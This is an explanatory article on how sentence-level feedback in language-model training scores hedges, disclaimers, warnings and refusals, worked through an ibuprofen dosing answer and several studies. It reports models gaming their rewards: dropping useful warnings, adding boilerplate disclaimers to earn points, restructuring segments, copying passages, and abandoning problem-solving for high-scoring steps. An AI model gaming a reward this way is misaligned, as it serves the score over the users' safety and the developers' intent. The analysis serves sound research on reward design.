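# How fine-grained feedback treats hedges, disclaimers and safety caveats

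## Sentence-level feedback and the kinds of caveat it judges

Fine-grained feedback trains a language model using judgements, by people or another model, of separate parts of an answer, such as a phrase, a sentence, a factual claim or a checklist item. Holistic feedback, which is older and still the usual practice, gives one score or preference for the whole answer. Developers turned to finer judgements mainly to get errors and padding out of long answers. But long answers also contain sentences meant to prevent harm or misunderstanding, such as a warning about a drug or an admission that the evidence is thin, and a scorer looking for errors and padding must score those sentences too.

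### How a model learns from scores

Most language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. A model trained only on a vast body of text can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the usual remedy, known as RLHF, into three steps. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers to teach it the question-and-answer format. They then show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and use thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable.

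Researchers call the model being trained the policy. The scorer, which supplies the reward, can be a trained reward model, a language model acting as a judge, or people.

The reward model rests on a simple assumption about choice. If two answers score $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Only the difference matters, so the scores have no natural zero, and a low number does not by itself mean that a piece of text is worthless. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

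$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y$ the answer. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want. If the penalty is too weak, the policy will drift towards answers that score well but that people don't like.

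A second method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does not use a separate reward model. It trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, again measured against the starting model. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning performs slightly better in most comparisons and that developers keep using DPO because it is much simpler to run.

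In mathematics and programming, developers increasingly replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. No program can check whether a warning was worth giving, so caveats remain a matter of judgement, and whether training encourages or discourages them depends on how developers set up the judging.

### An answer about ibuprofen

Suppose a user asks how much ibuprofen to take for back pain, and the model replies with five sentences:

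1. Adults can take one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day, at least four hours apart, and no more than six tablets in 24 hours.
2. Take them with food.
3. Ibuprofen may ease back pain only slightly.
4. If you take blood thinners or have ever had a stomach ulcer, ibuprofen is more likely to make your stomach bleed, which can be dangerous.
5. I am an AI, not a doctor.

The medical content is sound. The dose matches the NHS's *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)*, which also recommends taking the tablets "ideally with or after food". The FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label* is less strict, recommending food or milk only if the stomach is upset.

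The doubt about back pain is well supported. *Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs for acute low back pain* (2020), a systematic review covering ibuprofen and related drugs, found an average advantage over placebo of about 7 points on a 100-point pain scale in four trials with 815 participants. The reviewers judged the benefits small and "probably not clinically relevant". For chronic back pain, Cochrane, which publishes such reviews, found only low-quality evidence of a slight benefit.

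The FDA label lists past ulcers and blood thinners among the factors that raise the risk of bleeding. According to MedlinePlus' *Ibuprofen*, the US National Library of Medicine's page for patients, ulcers and bleeding can develop without warning symptoms and can kill. Users in these groups therefore cannot count on noticing a problem in time and need to be told about the risk beforehand.

### One number or five

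Under holistic feedback the whole reply receives one number, $R$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the simplest form of the resulting update, in its 2026 account of the method:

$$(R - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x), \qquad \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The baseline $b$ is roughly the expected score for that question, and the sum runs over the tokens of the answer, so every token's term gets the same multiplier. If the ibuprofen reply beats the baseline, training raises the probability of all five sentences, including "I am an AI, not a doctor". If the reply falls short, perhaps because the dose was wrong, training also makes the ulcer warning less likely. Over many answers these errors partly cancel, since sentences that appear more often in good replies gain on balance, but this is a slow and noisy way to learn how each sentence affected the score. Dividing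 the value of a whole answer among its parts is called credit assignment.

*ForkGRPO* (2026) measured how often a single score pushes part of an answer the wrong way in diffusion language models, which fill in text in parallel rather than strictly from left to right. It estimated how much each segment of an answer changed the expected final reward. In successful answers, about 1% to 5% of segments lowered the expected reward, yet a single score would have reinforced them. Among answers whose overall score gave little or no training signal, 3% to 17% contained at least one segment that made a difference. These shares are modest and the segments were not caveats, but the results show that an overall score can be wrong for parts of an answer.

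People also find whole answers hard to compare. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* that one long answer is rarely better than another in every respect. Their annotators agreed only moderately on which of two answers was better (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons, which raised the time per pair by 9%, from 419 to 455 seconds. The original model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, so that each version and the next formed a preference pair with a small, known difference. In a tournament judged by people, a model trained on these stepwise pairs reached a rating of 1634, against 1465 for one trained on ordinary comparisons. DPO can therefore also train a model on feedback about parts of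 an answer, provided the two answers in each pair differ little outside the part being judged.

The same study found negligible agreement between annotators on the exact passages and reasons, which should worry anyone who plans to judge caveats this way. CH-Wang and colleagues read this as a sign of varied preferences rather than conflict, because annotators did not have to mark every good and bad point and might well endorse a colleague's mark on seeing it. That is reasonable for style, but one annotator leaving a drug warning unmarked is very weak evidence about the warning's worth.

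*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that when people have judged only the whole answer, spreading that judgement over single tokens amplifies its noise. It favours the sentence as the main unit because people tend to judge by sentences or similar units of meaning (is this claim correct, is this refusal appropriate?), while a lone token often means little. It also observes that sentences play different and complementary roles, and that dividing reward unevenly can suppress essential ones. Caveats seem like the kind of sentence that could be suppressed this way, though the paper does not single them out.

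A developer also can't get a reliable score for part of an answer by stopping an ordinary reward model halfway. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested seven such models. They picked the preferred of two complete answers 84% to 94% of the time. When given only the first half of each answer, they were right 48% to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The usual training uses only the score at the last token, which leaves the earlier scores as noise. Adding training terms that tie the earlier scores to the final one raised accuracy on half-answers to as much as 89%. Scores for parts of an answer have to come from a model trained to give them, like the separate reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness that Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*.

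When a whole reply gets a single score, a warning about ulcers and a line about not being a doctor both share the credit for a correct dose. Sentence-level feedback scores each caveat separately, and the scorer may not recognise the caveat's purpose.

### What each kind of caveat guards against

Here, "caveat" covers hedges, disclaimers, warnings and referrals. A partial refusal is a property of a whole answer, but scoring it raises the same difficulties.

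A hedge is wording that marks a claim as uncertain, either in the same sentence as the claim or in a separate one. It helps protect readers from acting on a claim with false confidence, such as someone who might keep taking tablets for weeks because they expect them to work. Hedges are easily confused with content. In "may ease back pain only slightly", the word "may" expresses doubt, while "only slightly" reports the size of an effect. Deleting the whole sentence as mere caution would therefore remove a finding too.

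A disclaimer, such as "I am an AI, not a doctor," describes the speaker. It guards against misplaced trust in the source, as when a user might take a chatbot's reply for a clinician's advice. It does nothing for a user who already knows what they are talking to. It may also serve the company that runs the model, but that is no reason to reward the sentence on the user's behalf.

A warning states that an action is dangerous, and for whom or when. Most people who ask about taking ibuprofen for back pain take no blood thinners and have never had an ulcer, so a warning about those risks changes nothing for them, but it may be the most important part of the reply for the few people it describes.

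A referral is advice to consult a professional or an emergency service. It protects readers who need something a written answer cannot supply, such as an examination, a medical record or immediate help. The ibuprofen reply contains no referral. The FDA label has several, including advice to see a doctor if the pain lasts more than ten days. A good referral includes a condition like this. Lambert's specimen answer about sleep ends by suggesting a clinician if the problems are persistent or severe. Without a condition, "consult a healthcare professional" is close to being another disclaimer.

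A partial refusal gives some of what the user asked for and withholds the rest. If the user went on to ask how many tablets would kill a person, the model might repeat the daily limit, explain how to reach a poison centre, and decline to name a lethal amount. This partial refusal could protect the user or someone else.

These names describe a sentence's form, which is a poor guide to its value. A sentence is protective if its value comes from preventing harm or error rather than from giving the requested information. "Take them with food" is protective, though few people would call it a caveat, while the line about not being a doctor is a caveat that protects hardly anyone. A caveat is boilerplate when a model repeats it in much the same words whatever the question.

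### Two opposite failures

Sentence scoring can remove useful caveats by treating them as filler. Suppose the scorer rates each sentence by how well it answers the question. The sentence giving the dose scores well. The ulcer warning contains no dose and is not news to most people who ask, so it looks like padding, and if padding is penalized, training makes the warning rarer. The users harmed by this are unlikely to complain, because a person who does not know that blood thinners matter cannot notice that a warning about them is missing. Span marking may also discourage useful caveats. The annotators in CH-Wang and colleagues' study marked 1,303 passages they disliked and only 145 they liked, which suggests that a caveat that irritates someone is much more likely to be marked than one that is useful but draws no attention.

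The opposite failure is to add useless caveats because each one earns points. Suppose the scorer adds a point for every safety phrase, perhaps following a rubric (a checklist of written criteria). "I am an AI, not a doctor" fits any medical question and requires no knowledge of the drug, so it is about the easiest way to earn a point. Training will then favour it, along with stock advice to seek professional help, whether the user asks about blood thinners or sunscreen. The answers grow longer, and a reader who has learned to skip the stock sentences may also skip the warning about ulcers.

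Both descriptions are inferences from the form of the reward. The closest measurement comes from Wu and colleagues, who found that answers were shorter and less complete when relevance was weighted more heavily, but their questions were factual and had no particular bearing on safety.

The same model can have both failures. If a relevance score penalises the ulcer warning and a loosely worded safety criterion accepts any mention of the model's limits, the highest-scoring reply gives the dose, leaves out the warning about bleeding, and ends with "I am an AI, not a doctor".

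## What happens to a caveat when each sentence earns its own reward

Sentence rewards can only reflect qualities that someone has labelled. When Wu and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, they labelled three kinds of fault: irrelevance, falsehood and missing information. Under this scheme, a warning can count as irrelevant or unverifiable, but there is no label for the serious harm it might prevent.

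### Three faults and their weights

The experiment used ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions such as "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" (two men held the office that year). The model, T5-large, received a few Wikipedia passages with each question and had to write a short explanatory answer from them. Wu and colleagues first trained it on 1,000 human-written answers. They then had it answer about 3,350 more questions and paid 15 crowd workers, chosen through a qualifying test, to mark the errors.

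Two workers rarely marked exactly the same words, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence (the text between one comma or semicolon and the next) contained something irrelevant, and 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error. The annotators in CH-Wang and colleagues' study, who marked whatever they liked or disliked, agreed far less, so concrete definitions probably help annotators agree. But people can also agree closely on a definition that leaves out warnings.

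Each kind of fault then got its own scorer:

| Fault | Part scored | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Sub-sentence | +1 if clear, −1 if at fault | 0.3 |
| False or unverifiable | Sentence | +1 if clear, −1 if at fault | 0.5 |
| Incomplete | Whole answer | A number on a continuous scale | 0.3 |

The reward at token $t$ combines them:

$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

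Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that scorer $k$ gives segment $j$, and $w_k$ is that scorer's weight. The segment's last token is $T_j^k$, so the policy receives each score at the end of the segment. The final term penalizes drift from the starting model, with $\beta = 0.3$ in this experiment.

The timing of a score determines which words it affects most. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), predicts the future reward at every token and adjusts the policy when the actual reward is better or worse than predicted. In the update for a given token, a prediction error $k$ tokens later is weighted by $(\gamma\lambda)^k$, where $\gamma$ is at most 1 and $\lambda$ was 0.95. An error thirty tokens later therefore has about a fifth of its full weight or less. As a result, a bad score for a warning mainly affects the warning itself and has much less effect on a dose given two sentences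 earlier.

### No label for protection

The workers' page of instructions does not mention hedges, warnings or advice. It describes an ideal response as the answer plus "crucial auxiliary information", meaning information that also appears in a reference answer written by a person. Anything else counts as irrelevant. Workers had to check for irrelevance before factual errors and could give each passage only one label, so they never checked the facts in a passage they had marked as irrelevant.

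Under these rules, whoever writes the reference answer to the ibuprofen question largely decides whether the ulcer warning matters. If the reference answer gives only the dose, the warning is irrelevant, and leaving it out doesn't count as an omission. If the reference answer includes the warning and the passages support it, the warning is crucial, and an answer without it is incomplete. A developer could therefore protect warnings by making sure that reference answers contain them. The labels would still not distinguish a warning about fatal bleeding from a useful remark about the tablet's coating, since both would be labeled relevant.

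Wu and colleagues also gave the relevance scorer little context, only the question and the answer, reasonably assuming that relevance does not depend on the passages. But a warning's relevance may depend on whether the reader has had an ulcer, and a question about the dose does not reveal that. The training labels were also strict. Even after the researchers discarded marked spans shorter than five words, which they thought were mostly trivial or the work of overcareful annotators, 7,379 of 15,438 sub-sentences were labeled irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent.

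Some schemes do have a label for hedges, but as a fault. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to write long image captions, using a judge that compares each caption with a reference and checks the differences against the image. The judge's instructions count a hedge as an error when the image supports a definite claim. That is a sensible rule, since otherwise a model could avoid mistakes by committing to nothing. A further penalty counts phrases such as "possibly" and "might be" and multiplies the caption's reward by

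$$\exp\big(-c \cdot \max(0,\, n_{\mathrm{amb}} - n_{\mathrm{free}})\big)$$

where $n_{\mathrm{amb}}$ is the number of such phrases, $n_{\mathrm{free}}$ is an allowance that depends on the caption's length, and $c$ sets the severity. Above the allowance, five justified doubts about a blurred photograph cost as much as five evasions about a sharp one.

### What a warning earns

Ignoring completeness and drift, a sentence's reward under Wu and colleagues' weights depends on two verdicts and the number of sub-sentences. The table assumes that the relevance scorer gives all of a sentence's sub-sentences the same verdict.

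| Sub-sentences | Relevant and true | Irrelevant but true | Irrelevant and unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | +1.1 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| 3 | +1.4 | −0.4 | −1.4 |

A true but irrelevant warning earns 0.5 for truth and loses 0.3 for each clause, with clauses split at commas. It scores +0.2 with one clause and −0.1 with two. The ulcer warning in the ibuprofen answer scores −0.4 because its two commas separate the people at risk, the bleeding and the danger into three clauses. "Ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding" would score +0.2. When the scorer labels warnings irrelevant, it penalises specific warnings more than vague ones, because saying who is at risk usually takes an extra clause.

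No worker could have marked the combination in the last column, since each stretch of text received only one label, but two separately trained scorers can produce it when they judge the same sentence. A warning could easily receive this combination. "Unverifiable" means that the supplied passages do not mention the claim, and passages chosen for a question about dosage may not mention ulcers. A correct warning drawn from general medical knowledge would then lose 1.4. The factuality scorer's training also left out sentences whose only marked fault was irrelevance, so it would be scoring an unfamiliar kind of sentence.

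The line "I am an AI, not a doctor" also scores badly, at −1.1, because it has two sub-sentences, does not answer the question and appears in no medical passage. This counts in the scheme's favour, since few readers would miss the line.

If the relevance scorer counts warnings as relevant, the reward can instead encourage too many of them. Every true, relevant clause that forms its own sentence earns +0.8, and the tenth earns as much as the first. The repetition label should catch a warning that restates an earlier one, but not a new warning about another rare side effect. Adding warnings then raises the total reward until the drift penalty or the completeness score offsets the gain.

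The drift penalty lets us estimate how much these differences matter. The policy that best balances reward against drift gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)$. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard result to explain why a stronger penalty shrinks a shortcut without removing it. If two answers differ only by one sentence worth $r$, training to this optimum multiplies the odds of including that sentence by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose the starting model gives the ulcer warning half the time and $\beta = 0.3$. The relevance verdict alone determines whether the warning earns −0.4, which lowers its frequency to about 21%, or +1.4, which raises it to about 99%. These figures are limits, because real training stops short of the optimum.

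### Adding scores or averaging them

PPO adds up the rewards in an answer, while other methods average them or take the lowest. This choice can determine whether the model learns to keep a warning, even when the warning's score stays the same. Suppose three sentences score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third is a warning. Removing it lowers the sum from 1.3 to 1.1, but raises the average from 0.43 to 0.55 and the lowest score from 0.2 to 0.3.

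| Rule | Without the warning | With the warning | Adding a sentence helps when its score is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.1 | 1.3 | above zero |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.43 | above the average of the others |
| Lowest score | 0.3 | 0.2 | never |

When an answer's score is the average of its sentence rewards, a warning needs a higher reward to avoid lowering the score as the other sentences improve. A warning with a reward of 0.2 raises the score if the other sentences average 0.1, but lowers it if they average more than 0.2. Developers who improve a model's direct answers could therefore make its warnings rarer without changing how they score warnings.

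Summing the scores avoids that problem, but the result depends on where zero lies. Subtracting 0.25 from every score keeps the order and spacing of the three sentences, but the warning now lowers the total from 0.60 to 0.55. The scores of an ordinary reward model have no natural zero, so for many caveats, an arbitrary feature of the scale determines whether they raise or lower the sum. Wu and colleagues' verdicts of +1 and −1 do have a fixed zero, but whether a true but irrelevant clause gains or loses reward still depends on the weights.

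There is fairly good evidence that averaging shortens answers, though it comes from rewards for factual support. Pham and colleagues returned to ASQA with newer models and rewarded the share of an answer's sentences that the passages supported. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards. Without a drift penalty, answers from Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, shrank from 74 words to 14. The reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 out of 100, while the share of expected short answers that appeared in the text fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. The model also learned to copy from the passages, since copied sentences are nearly always supported.

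Answers shrank less when training included a drift penalty. Pham and colleagues also trained a baseline in the style of Wu and colleagues, which credited each sentence separately for being supported. Across five sets of questions, Qwen3.5-9B's answers averaged 97 words before training, 83 after training on the average and 92 after training on separate sentences. For the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, the figures were 104, 59 and 108. Two Llama models showed almost no difference. Training on separate sentences kept the Qwen models' answers longer than training on the average did, but the results vary too much between models to support a general conclusion.

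A stricter rule rewards an answer only if every sentence has support, which is close to scoring the whole answer by its lowest-scoring sentence. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), one model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps under such a reward, because a short answer has fewer sentences that could be unsupported. Including a warning adds another sentence that could be unsupported.

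Adding up scores can also fail. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with a scorer that judged each step of the working. When they added up the step scores, the model learned to produce the preliminary thinking that scored well and stopped solving the problems. Performance collapsed by the 25th training step. Using the lowest step score instead kept training stable for much longer. This method suits proofs, where one false step can invalidate everything after it. It would be a poor choice for answers containing caveats, because if the scorer undervalued a warning, the whole answer would receive that warning's low score.

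Averaging has also done poorly for general answer quality. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) learns sentence scores from preferences between whole answers. A version with plain averaging scored 40.1%, compared with 44.0% for an ordinary reward model. That version also computed the sentence scores differently, so averaging may not be the only cause.

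### What happened to background information

Wu and colleagues did not study warnings; their closest measurement concerns auxiliary information, their term for background that helps a reader understand an answer. They trained three models that differed only in the weight on relevance. As that weight rose from 0.2 to 0.4, mean answer length fell from about 110 to 75, the completeness score fell from 0.241 to −0.231, and the factuality score (the share of sentences that the factuality scorer passed) fell from 0.860 to 0.760.

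A stronger demand for relevance made answers less accurate. According to the researchers, penalising background discouraged the model from drawing on the passages, so it answered directly and made more mistakes. Part of the drop could also come from a change in the mix of sentences. More than 80% of the factual errors that people had marked were in direct answers, so removing background takes out mostly correct sentences and leaves a higher share of error-prone ones. In either case, readers get fewer supporting sentences around a claim that is no more reliable than before.

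The researchers also removed one scorer at a time and trained again:

| Scorers used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

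Removing the relevance scorer produced very long answers, with a lot of text copied from the passages. Without the completeness scorer, answers were accurate and concise but left out relevant information. Removing the factuality scorer shortened answers the most, which fits the earlier calculation: a true but irrelevant clause scores +0.2 with the 0.5 reward for truth and −0.3 without it. In this scheme, the reward for truth may do more to keep caveats in an answer than the reward for completeness, even though completeness seems like the more obvious safeguard.

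One published example comes close to showing a lost caveat. The question was what it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that ran aground in 2012. The model trained with all three scorers answered that the disaster cost about $2 billion in total, including victims' compensation, towing and scrapping. The model trained without the factuality scorer answered that raising the ship cost about $2 billion. It left out what the figure covered, which made the statement false. This is a single example, but it shows how a sentence's accuracy can depend on a short qualification that looks like unnecessary detail in a direct answer.

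The relevance scorer, which matched the human label 69.6% of the time, was also weakest on auxiliary information. Wu and colleagues examined 20 of its mistakes and found that all of them involved such information, some of which it had wrongly penalised and some wrongly accepted. It rarely marked a direct answer as irrelevant. A warning is usually auxiliary to the question asked, so a scorer like this would probably make many of its errors on warnings.

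It is uncertain how far these results apply to safety advice. The questions were encyclopedic, so leaving out background makes a reader less informed but does no harm. Workers judging medical answers might consider warnings obviously relevant, and the reward would then encourage adding them. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that a relevance reward removes material that does not directly answer the question. Whether warnings count as such material depends on the instructions and the reference answers.

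Pham and colleagues report a result about refusals, which are closer to protective statements. Their method gives a sentence credit only if the passages support it, the model did not copy it, and it adds something to what was in the question. Training then compares each sentence's credit with the average for all the sentences written in reply to the same question. The method achieved its main aim, cutting the error rate of the sentences that models wrote themselves by 38% in the median case, and the models wrote 46% more supported sentences of their own. But refusals by Qwen3.5-9B fell from 4.94% to 0.22% of answers, including on questions that could not be answered from the passages, where a judge preferred the original model's refusal.

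The arithmetic explains why uncredited sentences can disappear so thoroughly. If credit were all or nothing and a share $p$ of the sentences earned it, a sentence with no credit would receive a training signal of

$$-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

That is −1 when half the sentences earn credit and −3 when nine in ten do. The actual method grades credit by the checker's confidence, so the exact values differ, but the signal against an honest "the passages do not answer this" generally grows stronger as the other sentences improve. Pham and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal only if every sentence declined to answer, so their measurement covers only complete refusals and does not show what happened to single hedges.

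Going back to one score for the whole answer would not necessarily protect caveats. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, rewarding captions with the judge's single overall score made them much shorter and left out more facts, while rewards built from separate claims kept them longer. A judge that gives one score can also favour a very cautious answer, and nobody could tell from the score alone.

### Dropped, folded in or left at the end

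When the reward discourages a standalone warning, the model can omit it or fold it into a sentence that scores well. The dose sentence in the ibuprofen answer has three sub-sentences and earns +1.4 if the scorers rate it relevant and true. Adding the ulcer warning as its own sentence brings the total to +1.0 if the relevance scorer rejects it. If the model instead begins the dose sentence with "Adults not on blood thinners can take", it adds no comma and still earns +1.4, as long as the scorer accepts the longer clause. It probably would, since the insertion is four words and Wu and colleagues discarded irrelevant passages that short from the training data.

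The folded version still warns one of the two groups at risk before they read the dose, but it leaves out the ulcers, the bleeding and the reason to take either seriously. Hedges should survive this pressure better than warnings do. A "may" inside a claim never forms its own sub-sentence, and it can help the factuality score because a weaker claim is easier to support. A hedge that stands alone, such as "The evidence for back pain is weak", doesn't have these advantages.

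This prediction follows from the form of the reward, and the nearest evidence for it again comes from mathematics. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues compared each step's score with an average taken per step, which put answers with many steps at a disadvantage. The model learned to write its whole solution as one long step. When the number of segments affects the reward, a model can earn more by changing where segments begin and end, without improving their content. Anyone who counts standalone caveats before and after training should therefore check whether the missing ones have moved into other sentences.

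A caveat's position matters too, because warnings often come late in an answer, and ordinary preference training seems to teach a model less about late sentences. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut off the ends of the answers in several preference datasets and trained reward models on what was left. On one dataset, a reward model trained on full answers picked the better answer in 75.9% of a benchmark's test pairs. Accuracy was also 75.9% with the first half of each answer and 76.4% with the first 40%, but it fell to 70.0% with the first third and 69.9% with the first quarter. On another dataset, accuracy was 72.2% with the first half and 66.0% with full answers.

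The pattern also appears in text written by people. Using human-written answers and human preferences, Qi and colleagues found 70.1% accuracy for full answers and 70.6% for the first half. They also compared a model trained with DPO to its starting model, token by token. The two differed most near the beginning of an answer and grew more alike as it went on.

Nikulkov found that ordinary reward models do little better than guessing when they see only half an answer, but those models were trained on complete answers, whereas Qi and colleagues trained theirs on the halves themselves. Together, the results suggest that the opening of an answer usually contains enough to predict which answer people prefer, but that a reward model needs suitable training to use it.

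People may still care how an answer ends, despite this finding. In most pairs in these datasets, a missing warning probably didn't decide which answer people preferred, so a reward model could ignore closing warnings and lose very little accuracy. Qi and colleagues caution that training on shortened answers may improve benchmark results while moving models further from what people value.

Whole-answer preferences therefore probably act most strongly on an opening caveat such as "I am an AI, not a doctor" and only weakly on a warning in the last sentence, which stays close to what the starting model would have written. With sentence rewards, the closing warning is scored separately and at full weight, so a mistaken label that would have made little difference under a whole-answer preference can remove it.

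## Working out what a protective sentence is worth

A developer needs some idea of what a warning is worth to say that its label is mistaken. A warning is valuable because of the harm it prevents, which the developer can't see by rereading the sentence. But they can roughly estimate its value from who reads the warning and what would happen to those readers without it.

### Harm prevented, minus the cost of reading

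The value of a protective sentence is the expected harm it prevents minus the cost of reading it. Averaged over everyone who asks the question, this is

$$V = q\,h\,e\,L - c$$

where $q$ is the share of readers at risk, $h$ is the chance that an at-risk reader comes to harm without the sentence, $e$ is the fraction of that harm the sentence prevents, $L$ is the cost of one harm, and $c$ is the cost of reading.

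Suppose 1,000 people ask about ibuprofen for back pain. Twenty of them take blood thinners or have had an ulcer, and two of those twenty would suffer a serious bleed. The ulcer warning prevents one of the two bleeds. If a bleed counts as 1,000 units of harm and reading the warning is a burden of 0.1 units per person, the warning prevents 1,000 units and adds 100, for a net benefit of 0.9 units per reader. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how often ibuprofen causes bleeding.

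The line "I am an AI, not a doctor" is a similar burden to read. Suppose it leads a few people to check with a pharmacist and so prevents 1% of the harm. That saves 20 units out of 2,000, or 0.02 per reader, so the line's net value is −0.08 per reader. It would have to prevent more than 5% of the harm to be worth including.

The same sentence can be worth very different amounts in different conversations. If the user has mentioned taking warfarin, a blood thinner, then $q$ is 1 and the ulcer warning is worth +49.9. If the user has ruled out both blood thinners and ulcers, it is worth −0.1. When nothing is known about the user, the warning is worth including if more than 2 readers in 1,000 are at risk. The fraction $e$ should include only harm that this sentence prevents, so it leaves out readers who would have heeded the similar warning on the packet.

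Besides taking time to read, a warning can frighten people away from a drug that would have helped them. If 10 of the 980 readers who are not at risk gave up relief worth 5 units each, the ulcer warning's value would fall from 0.9 to 0.85. Caveats also draw attention away from one another. If the disclaimer caused one reader in ten to skip the ulcer warning, readers would lose an average of 0.1 units of protection, and the disclaimer's value would fall from −0.08 to −0.18. A scorer that looks at one sentence at a time would miss this loss, because it occurs in a different sentence. Finding out how large these side effects are requires measurements on readers.

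### Votes and outcomes

Ordinary preference data can easily miss the value of a rare but serious warning. Suppose a developer recruits raters who resemble the readers, shows them the ibuprofen answer with and without the ulcer warning, and asks which they would rather have received. For 98% of them, the warning only adds reading, which leaves them 0.1 units worse off. The other 2% gain 49.9 units each on average, but they can't show how much they gain by choosing between two answers.

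Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways a reward model cannot observe, standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that raters choose an answer over the alternatives. This ranking can differ from one based on average benefit. With two answers, the Borda winner is the one most people choose. If every rater picks the answer that suits them, the version with the warning wins 2% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it $\ln(0.98/0.02)$, or about 3.9 points, below the version without the warning.

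Real raters are less consistent, but the warning still gets a negative score when their choices are noisy. Under the usual model of choice, a rater who would lose 0.1 units picks the answer with the warning with probability $\sigma(-0.1)$, or 47.5%, and a rater who would gain 49.9 units almost always picks it. Overall, the answer with the warning wins 48.6% of comparisons, so the warning's learned score is −0.06, although its average value is +0.9. This happens because $\sigma$ flattens out near 1, so a gain of 50 units raises the chance of being picked barely more than a gain of 5.

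Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how large this loss can get. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method achieves. Suppose benefits lie between 0 and 1, and $s$ measures how sharply raters' choices respond to differences in benefit. Even with unlimited comparisons and no drift penalty, the distortion of RLHF is at least about $s$ when $s$ is large. With a limit on drift, it can grow exponentially with $s$. If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about $s/2$.

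Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that looks for a policy no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, reaches that $s/2$ limit. But it would not keep the ulcer warning, because with only two answers and no limit on drift, it also picks the one that wins more comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the few who need the money. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists "minority erasure" among the failures to expect from averaging users' preferences in this way.

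Asking raters for numbers instead of choices helps in principle. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting numerical ratings by least squares recovers the average benefit, which here is $0.98 \times (-0.1) + 0.02 \times 49.9 = +0.9$. But this works only if at-risk raters take part, and a random panel of three has no at-risk members 94% of the time. A developer could instead tell raters how many readers are at risk and how serious the harm is, then ask them to judge on behalf of all likely readers. The raters would then be estimating the terms of the formula, and for a drug warning, a developer can probably get better estimates from medical sources.

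Tracking what happens to users does not solve the problem that harm is rare. Of the 1,000 readers, 998 come to no harm without the warning, and 999 come to no harm with it. A trial would need roughly 23,000 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A method that learned from single outcomes would count leaving out the warning as a success 99.8% of the time.

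*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) addresses this confusion between good choices and good luck. In one of its test tasks, the first action selects one of two branches. On one branch the last action determines the reward, and on the other a coin flip does. After a winning flip, the last action should get no credit, since a different action would have done just as well. Of the methods compared, only the paper's own gave the correct credit to both the first and the last action. The tasks were small and artificial, and none involved language models, but the same reasoning applies to warnings, because an unwarned user who stays well is usually someone the warning could not have helped.

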